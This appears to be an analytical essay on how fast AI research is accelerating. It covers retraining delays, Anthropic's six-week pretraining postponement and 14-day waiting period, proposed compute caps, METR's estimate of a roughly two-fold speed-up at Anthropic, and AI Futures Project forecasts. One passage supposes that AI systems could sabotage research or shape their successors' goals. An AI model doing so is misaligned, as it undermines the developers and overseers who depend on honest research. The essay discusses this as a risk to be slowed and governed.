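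These limits affect retraining most in the fastest scenarios. In the earlier example with r = 2.5 and a ceiling 88 doublings away, the pace peaks at about 75 times its level at full automation. Including retraining through the N + 1 rule lowers this peak to about 45 times, but this requires runs to become 45 times shorter too. A run that took 90 days at full automation would have to take two days. If runs had already fallen to 11 days by full automation, they would have to take six hours, and a run with a million steps would have to complete about 46 steps per second.

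At the median of r = 1.2, the pace rises by only a third after full automation, so training runs would need to shorten by about a quarter. The N + 1 rule is therefore most believable in scenarios where retraining matters least, and it may be far too optimistic about the most explosive ones.

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their feedback loops take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because the time between model generations matters so much for acceleration.

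### Improvements that avoid the delay

A company can avoid much of the delay if it can keep improving the model it already has. In the example with a 90-day delay, the pace doubled in 12 weeks when half of the progress could be used immediately, compared with 21 weeks when all of it needed a new training run. This calculation assumes both kinds of improvement are equally useful and equally easy to keep finding.

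Davidson and Houlden think post-training improvements could have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. Ord likewise expects the gains from better scaffolding alone to run out quickly.

Chan and colleagues name repeated post-training and more efficient pretraining as ways to avoid the delay, but say it is unclear how much either can achieve. They also find no direct evidence on how much long training runs would limit automated research. To find out, a company could record which of its improvements needed new pretraining, how much each one helped the company's research, and how long each took to come into use.

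If quick improvements run out, the delay will matter more over time. Progress could speed up within weeks of full automation as AI systems improve the existing model, then slow down until a new base model is ready.

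## Waiting periods before a new model may do research

A company can deliberately add to the delay from retraining by keeping a finished model out of research for a set time. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a short waiting period of this kind and proposed a longer one for the whole industry. He also said that Anthropic had postponed its next large training run. These measures act at different points in the research cycle, and forecasters expect them to have very different effects.

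### What Amodei announced

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if Anthropic hasn't made enough progress by January.

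After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He also wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency lengthen the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises him for not adopting the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

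Forecasters also call a waiting period a deployment lag. Amodei compares its effect on the feedback loop to that of a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

### How much delay the forecasts predict

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's simulation of automated research. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

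| Measure | Delay to full automation (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | – |

Lifland gives a single range of 3.5 to 5 months for waits of 60 to 90 days. The table pairs 3.5 months with the 60-day wait and 5 months with the 90-day wait, which is an assumption. Full automation here means AI that matches the best human researchers. Lifland estimates that postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

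Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The start date matters because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect full automation in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A law that took effect a year later could miss much of the period it was meant to slow.

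Gould and Bostock's delays are longer than Lifland's, probably because superintelligence comes later and more waits have added up by then. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they come from the same model, so their consistency is little evidence that the model is right.

### Why the delay grows with each generation

During each wait, research carries on with an older model. A simple example shows how this produces the pattern in the table.

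Suppose each new model takes as much work as a company can do in 180 days at its starting pace, and each one doubles the pace of research. Without a waiting period, the company finishes the first model on day 180, the second 90 days later, the third 45 days after that, and the fifth on day 349.

If each model has to wait 60 days before doing research, today's pace depends on the best model the company had 60 days ago. The first model is still ready on day 180, but research continues at the old pace until day 240. During the wait, the company makes 60 days' worth of progress instead of the 120 it would have made with the new model. The new model then needs 30 days to make up the difference, so the second model arrives 30 days late.

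| Model | Finished without a wait | Delay with 14-day waits | Delay with 60-day waits | Delay with 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 180 | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Second | Day 270 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Third | Day 315 | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Fourth | Day 338 | 21 days | 83 days | 113 days |
| Fifth | Day 349 | 28 days | 101 days | 146 days |

At first, each wait delays progress by half the length of the wait, because research during it runs at half the pace it could have reached. These delays add up because every generation has to wait.

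With longer waits, the pattern changes once models arrive quickly. Under the 60-day rule, the company finishes the fourth model before the third has completed its wait, so for a while its researchers use a model two generations old. But the wait adds fewer days to each generation, because each would have taken so little time without it. The fourth model would have taken 23 days, and working at half speed adds only another 23.

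The example's numbers are arbitrary, so its close match with Lifland's estimates is partly luck. The patterns they share are more informative. In both, the delay roughly equals the wait at one milestone and is nearly twice the wait at a later one, and a long wait causes less delay per day of waiting than a short one. Gould and Bostock's results also show this last pattern, with a delay of 2.6 times the wait for a 14-day wait and 2.1 times for a 60-day wait.

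This is also why adding up the waits overstates the delay. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, and multiplies six by 14 days to get 84 days, assuming for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits. If research continued at half the possible pace, the same six waits would delay progress by 42 days.

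The effect of a waiting period depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If new models didn't speed it up at all, a wait would cause no delay. In the main example, the pace doubles with every 180 days' worth of progress, and a 60-day wait lengthens the time to the fifth model by 29 percent. If the pace doubled with every 90 days' worth of progress, the same wait would lengthen that time by about half. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, presents this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the policy to have little effect.

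### Why one postponed run matters less

Suppose the company in the example holds back only its first new model, for six weeks. It loses 21 days, and every later model arrives 21 days late, but the time between one model and the next stays the same. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues that a pause may add no time to the most critical period, and could even shorten it, if the pause ends before that period begins.

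Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's postponed run is much lower than 21 days. Losing 2 to 3 days in six weeks would mean research ran about 5 to 7 percent slower than if the run had stayed on schedule.

The loss can be that small because Anthropic is postponing a pretraining run, not holding back a finished model. Its researchers can keep using their best model and improve it with further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They can apply methods they discover during the six weeks to the run, so the resulting model should be better than the one planned for November. The company could also use the chips reserved for pretraining to run more experiments in the meantime.

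Lifland doesn't explain why he thinks the estimate is slightly low. One possible reason is that the model behind it, like the simulation of a ten-fold cut in compute built on that model, understates how much progress slows without new pretraining. If the gains from further training an old model diminish quickly, postponing its replacement slows progress more.

The effect also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. If so, the postponement would have had an even smaller effect than Lifland calculates. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

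### What the wait covers and when it starts

The forecasts apply the wait to every improvement, but Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could therefore avoid waiting by introducing many updates, each only slightly better than the last.

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a rule that would close this gap. Each version of a model would be compared with the last one that completed its wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new wait. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact version, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. Wang would start with a 10-day wait and possibly extend it to 90 days, partly because some problems in more capable models take longer to find.

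Her rule would let the company continue training a model during the waiting period. She considered blocking training too, but expects companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. New methods would also accumulate unused, and their benefits would arrive together once training resumed. Postponing a pretraining run has the same weakness.

When the wait begins matters most for short waits. The earlier retraining schedule allowed 14 days to test a new model before researchers used it. If Anthropic already tests its models for that long, a 14-day wait that begins when training ends adds no delay, while a 60-day wait adds 46 days. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The forecast delays of two and four weeks therefore apply only if the wait is added to any delay the company would have chosen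 anyway.

### Waiting periods and compute caps

A government could instead cap the share of a company's compute that may be used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would cover experiments, data generation, training and the AI systems that help with this work.

At their made-up company, capabilities research uses 64 percent of compute, so the cap would leave that research with less than a quarter of its former compute. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, software progress would immediately become about 3.2 times slower. A waiting period, by contrast, has no effect until the company has a better model that it isn't allowed to use for research.

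The next table compares the two policies in the doubling example. The cap here is milder and halves the pace of research throughout. The table includes the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggested in August.

| Policy | Days to first model | To second | To third | To fourth | To fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 90 | 45 | 23 | 11 | 349 |
| 60-day wait | 180 | 120 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 450 |
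| Nine-month wait | 180 | 180 | 135 | 90 | 68 | 653 |
| Cap that halves the pace | 360 | 180 | 90 | 45 | 23 | 698 |
| Cap and 60-day wait | 360 | 210 | 120 | 75 | 45 | 810 |

The cap delays the fifth model slightly more than the nine-month wait does, but more than half of the cap's delay comes before the first model. The last two models take 68 days under the cap and 158 under the nine-month wait. Even under the 60-day wait, which adds far less time in total, they take 75 days. In August, the AI Futures Project also found that, compared with limits on compute, a waiting period allowed faster progress while AI was less capable and slower progress once it was more capable.

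In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. They think the two are close enough that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

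Another option is a freeze, which would bar companies from doing research with any AI above a set level of capability. In the example, a freeze at the second model would hold the pace at four times its starting level, and each later model would take 45 days. Progress would continue but stop accelerating. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could maintain such a limit only if it set the level fairly high.

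The policies affect companies differently. A cap frees chips for other uses, and in one of Larsen and Dean's examples the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. A waiting period leaves the chips in research but makes them less productive. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on compute but prefers blocking the training and use of models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland disagrees with that preference.

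Neither policy would be easy to enforce. For a waiting period, auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. They would also need a reliable account of all the company's chips, as Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), because the company could otherwise run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

### Is the added time worth having?

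In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals wouldn't provide that much time. They estimate that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, and the 14 days Anthropic has promised would add little more than a month. Häggström finds the promise so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years and probably an international agreement.

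Yet Lifland calls even the 14-day wait "non-negligible", and thinks it would be useful practice for longer waits. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research and governance. A waiting period would also delay when AI could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. And the public would probably get to use new models before those models began to speed up research, which would give society more warning.

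The critics are right that a waiting period adds little calendar time. The case for waiting is stronger when the added time is compared with the length of the period it affects. In the example, a 60-day wait adds 101 days, 41 of them in the last two steps, which would otherwise have lasted only 34 days. Lifland's medians similarly suggest that one and a half to three months of the delay would come after full automation, when progress may be fastest.

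A few extra months might be enough to test a model more thoroughly or fix a security problem, but probably not to negotiate a treaty. A much longer wait would help more, and Amodei's proposed law would allow the agency to impose one. In the example, extending the wait from 60 days to nine months increases the delay to the fifth model from 101 days to 304.

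## Speed-ups measured inside AI companies

A waiting period delays progress only to the extent that the model it holds back would have sped up research. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on AI companies' own statements about the size of that effect. Then, in October, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

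### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews, and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data included scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

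METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, a range based on judgement rather than a statistical interval.

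Well-specified tasks are those that software or a language model can grade. A speed-up on these tasks is close to an overall speed-up, but it leaves out work that is hard to grade, where METR's own tests suggest that models lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

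Readers can't check the main conclusion, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. According to METR, the redactions removed more than half of the evidence it had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

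*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In the dispute over experiment compute, this is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips will soon cancel the gains from more labour, but outsiders can't check the finding because the bottleneck analysis is redacted.

METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

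### How benchmark scores become a speed-up

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. An index like this has to compare models that took different tests. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had answered different questions. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores. In its simplest form,

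expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>difficulty − ability</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it, and a model one unit more able scores 73 percent. If enough models have taken overlapping tests, they can all be placed on one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

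To look for acceleration, analysts plot an index of AI ability against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. If the index rose 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 19 points a year after it, progress sped up 1.9 times. METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025 is a speed-up of 1.9 times.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
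| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2 |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method adds further uncertainty, as the second row shows. Scores alone don't determine how far apart the benchmarks lie on the scale, and the farther apart one assumes the hardest benchmarks are, the faster a model that masters them one after another seems to be improving. Brinsa reports that most of the assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well, so the data can't rule out a speed-up as small as 1.1.

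Saturated benchmarks, on which models already score close to 100 percent, make this worse, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. By the formula above, going from 98 to 99 percent raises a model's estimated ability by about as much as going from 50 to 67 percent, so a few faulty questions can noticeably change the result when scores are this high.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 too low. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so score higher on its own index than in Epoch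 AI's tests.

The estimated speed-up also depends on where the breakpoint is placed, especially when few models come after it. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the same kind of analysis in the spring gave a speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28 for Mythos Preview, depending on where the second line began. With so few points, one unusually large model can look like the start of a faster trend.

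The unreleased models help with this problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the safety report published with a model). METR dated each model from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

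A slow baseline could also make recent progress look unusually fast, and Anthropic did have a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. But the baseline for the field as a whole was fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, just after METR's baseline period begins. This earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, long before AI did much research. So a doubling in the pace of progress does not by itself show that AI caused it.

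### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. The 80 percent is a share of the increase in speed, so if progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast.

Greenblatt's formulas show how much research labour AI would have to add to produce such a speed-up. The next table assumes, as he does, that software accounts for two thirds of progress and that compute keeps growing at its old rate.

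| Measured pace | Pace with AI's 80 percent alone | Software speed-up required | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 9.3 |

The range that METR considers unsurprising therefore corresponds to a labour uplift of less than 2 to more than 9. All of it would come from partial automation. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. If METR is right about the pace, a large part of the speed-up has come before full automation. Davidson and Houlden expected this, and called the sudden jump in their main simulation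 a simplification.

Growth in compute could also explain an acceleration in the index, but only if compute grew faster than before. The compute used for training has grown quickly for years, so it was already pushing up the index during the baseline period. METR says it can confidently rule out faster growth in training compute.

Extra experiment compute is harder to rule out as an explanation using public evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with twice the experiment compute its old trend predicted would improve its software about 1.4 times as fast, even without help from AI. Moving chips from other research to capabilities research would have a similar effect. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion.

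Hiring may also have contributed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR's figure of 80 percent is its own estimate, based on these accounts and unpublished data.

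Retraining delays make it even harder to tell how much of the speed-up AI caused, because a benchmark score reflects research done before the model's training began. In the retraining schedule used earlier, a pretraining discovery takes about 205 days to reach a finished model. Scores from late October 2026 would therefore include pretraining discoveries only up to early April. Models finished in October 2025, when the index began to rise faster, would include them only up to about March 2025, when AI helped researchers much less. This fits METR's view that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

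If AI's help has kept growing since April, the pace of research at Anthropic may now be higher than the index indicates. The delay would matter less if most of the recent gains came from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

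In February, Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It relied partly on a survey of employees, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and how the company asked the questions. In its review, METR agreed with the conclusion about risk but disagreed that the evidence supported it. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it fully.

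In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's commentary on the document.

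The private version of that report was less definite. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had sped up 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

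METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also finds that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic said in its prospectus for going public that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on November 10 it told investors that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current models. On November 9, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected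 acceleration as well as observed acceleration.

The filing is therefore a forecast, and adds little to METR's measurement. METR's estimates may already meet the threshold, depending on how strictly one reads the second condition. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks they do. But if AI has to produce the whole doubling by itself, 80 percent of a doubling gives a pace of 1.8, slightly short of the required 2.

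### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind's models also write most of its production code. Yet Decrypt reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and greater organisational investment.

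The two companies could really differ. Anthropic's staff may use better agents, have reorganised more of their work around them, or have had more experiments waiting for someone to write the code. But the differences in method could be enough to explain the public results. The lowest estimate from METR's alternative analyses, a speed-up of 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from steady progress. Google DeepMind also uses its own index, and an index with different benchmarks and assumptions about their difficulty could show a different change in pace.

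The companies' results also depend on how analysts treat recent models that score above the trend. METR had several such models from Anthropic, which made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump. A company with one high score and a known increase in compute has good reason to attribute the score to that increase. If Google DeepMind's next few models also score above the old trend without another unusual increase in compute, its results will look more like Anthropic's.

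The share of code that AI writes can't settle the matter, since it is high at both companies. Google DeepMind also reports that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, but this is only slightly more informative. If the other 12 percent took people no time and AI didn't help with the rest, labour uplift for coding would be only 1.14. It could be much larger if "steering" often means writing one sentence of instruction for a change that would once have taken a day.

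In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The difference in emphasis from the October report may reflect changes since then, or just a looser use of terms in an interview.

Both statements could also be true. As improvements get harder to find, a company needs more research effort just to keep up its pace. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in each year's gains, without making them larger than the previous year's. METR's estimate for Anthropic, by contrast, concerns a change in the pace itself.

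OpenAI has published no comparable estimate of its overall pace. Its data show that agents are rapidly getting better at completing tasks without help, but don't measure how much faster its models improve as a result.

### From faster employees to faster progress

Employees' estimates of AI's effect are much higher than company-wide estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. Staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

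METR has long been cautious about such answers because of a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, AI made them take 19 percent longer, which means they overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

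The trial is weak evidence about the effect of current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In newer data from METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. By then, many developers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were the most likely to be missing from the comparison. This probably made the gain look too small.

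People may also estimate their speed-up correctly but overestimate how much value it adds. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large, and its own staff reported smaller gains than other participants did.

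Speed and value differ partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher used to run 10 experiments a month and now runs 30. If the extra 20 are each worth a quarter as much as one of the original 10, the researcher is three times as fast but produces only 1.5 times as much value. This could easily apply to Anthropic's staff, who now run experiments they used to think weren't worth a day or two of coding.

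Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research sets a much stricter test for such claims. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up its AI tools and instead have every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. In April, he thought a gain that large was very unlikely and guessed that AI made staff about 1.55 times as productive. By his formulas, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

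A 12-fold uplift in this strict sense would speed up overall progress almost three-fold, at the top of METR's range. But the poll was about the most capable internal model in October, and staff had probably used weaker models for most of the year that the index covers. The poll could therefore be accurate for October but a poor guide to the year's average.

Cotra argues that the polls may not be far off even if the pace of progress has only doubled. If AI as a whole improves twice as fast without extra growth in compute, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9.

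Cotra then adds an effect that Greenblatt's formulas leave out. At the old pace, hiring and growth in compute made up for improvements getting harder to find. At twice the pace, a company uses up the easier improvements twice as quickly, so labour also has to grow faster than before to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required uplift is about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

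This argument is sound, but the close match between 10 and the staff's 12 is weak support for either figure. The 10 is based on METR's estimate of the overall pace, and would be far lower if the true speed-up were 1.4. The 12 comes from an emoji poll on a question that staff tend to answer too generously. It is also unclear how much harder improvements became over a few months, and adjusting for this is what raises Cotra's estimate above the 4.2 in the table.

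### Counting code

Estimates based on the amount of code produced don't depend on people's impressions. In his calculation for Anthropic, Kwa starts from an eight-fold increase in merged code. He argues that all the standard economic models he considered imply a labour uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

The most important assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Anthropic says the eight-fold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. AI may write longer code for the same job, and easier coding encourages people to build tools they would once have done without.

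Code can also pass its tests without being good. An informal study in METR's *Notes* found that when changes by recent AI agents passed a popular benchmark's automated tests, people who maintain software projects would still have rejected roughly half of them. Anthropic counts only code that the company merged, so its figure may be off by less.

If only half of the code were useful, the eight-fold increase would count as four-fold, but Kwa's estimate of labour uplift would fall only from 2.8 to 2. Greenblatt's formulas would then give an overall speed-up of 1.3 instead of 1.5. The estimate from code alone is therefore lower than the speed-up METR found, but it leaves out any help that AI gives with other research tasks.

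### Looking for faster progress in public data

Public data would let outsiders check for acceleration without a company's permission. Revenue is one candidate, since it reflects what customers will pay for rather than benchmark scores. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight-fold in early 2026.

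The apparent rapid acceleration in total revenue did not require any single company's growth to accelerate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic's ten-fold, so the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Todd expects a real acceleration only if Anthropic keeps up roughly its old growth rate after it accounts for most of the revenue.

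Discoveries measure research progress more directly than revenue does. In an August study that also appears in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. Such records count finished results, so code that leads nowhere doesn't raise the count. Many also go back to before AI could help, which provides a baseline.

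The number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking. If cheap AI tools lead ten times as many people to search for security flaws, they will report more flaws even if none of them works faster. A count also treats a minor improvement to an algorithm the same as a major one.

For AI research itself, the larger problem is that leading companies no longer publish many of their best methods, so an acceleration inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind could leave little trace in public records of new algorithms. Estimates of the companies' own algorithmic progress would correspond most closely to a software speed-up. METR saw Anthropic's estimates, which were among the evidence the company redacted.

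## Forecasts that combine these mechanisms

Predicting when AI research will be fully automated requires a measure of the current speed-up and assumptions about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, how much a shortage of experiment compute will matter, and how long new models will take to train. The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed forecasts. Since April 2025, it has moved its dates by several years, first later and then earlier.

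### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The year 2027 was the group's single most likely date, not its median. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a member of the team, gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and the others' medians as later, and suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

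The forecast behind the scenario divided the year into gaps between milestones. For each gap, the forecasters estimated how long today's researchers would need without AI, and how many times faster AI would make them at the start and end of the gap. If people alone would need four years and the speed-up rises smoothly from 5 to 20, the gap takes a little over five months. The forecast held compute fixed, and each doubling of the speed-up took about 70 percent as long as the one before.

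### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this calculation with a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. The same equations apply throughout, but different parts of them matter at different times.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model starts from METR's time horizon and a guess at the horizon an automated coder needs. It then adjusts the trend, because compute and staff may grow more slowly while AI speeds up research. It also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. The argument is that AI able to beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point.

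The second stage lasts until AI also has the research taste of the best human researcher. The project calls such a system a "superhuman AI researcher", which amounts to full automation at a high standard. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding helps when compute for experiments is scarce, how good AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

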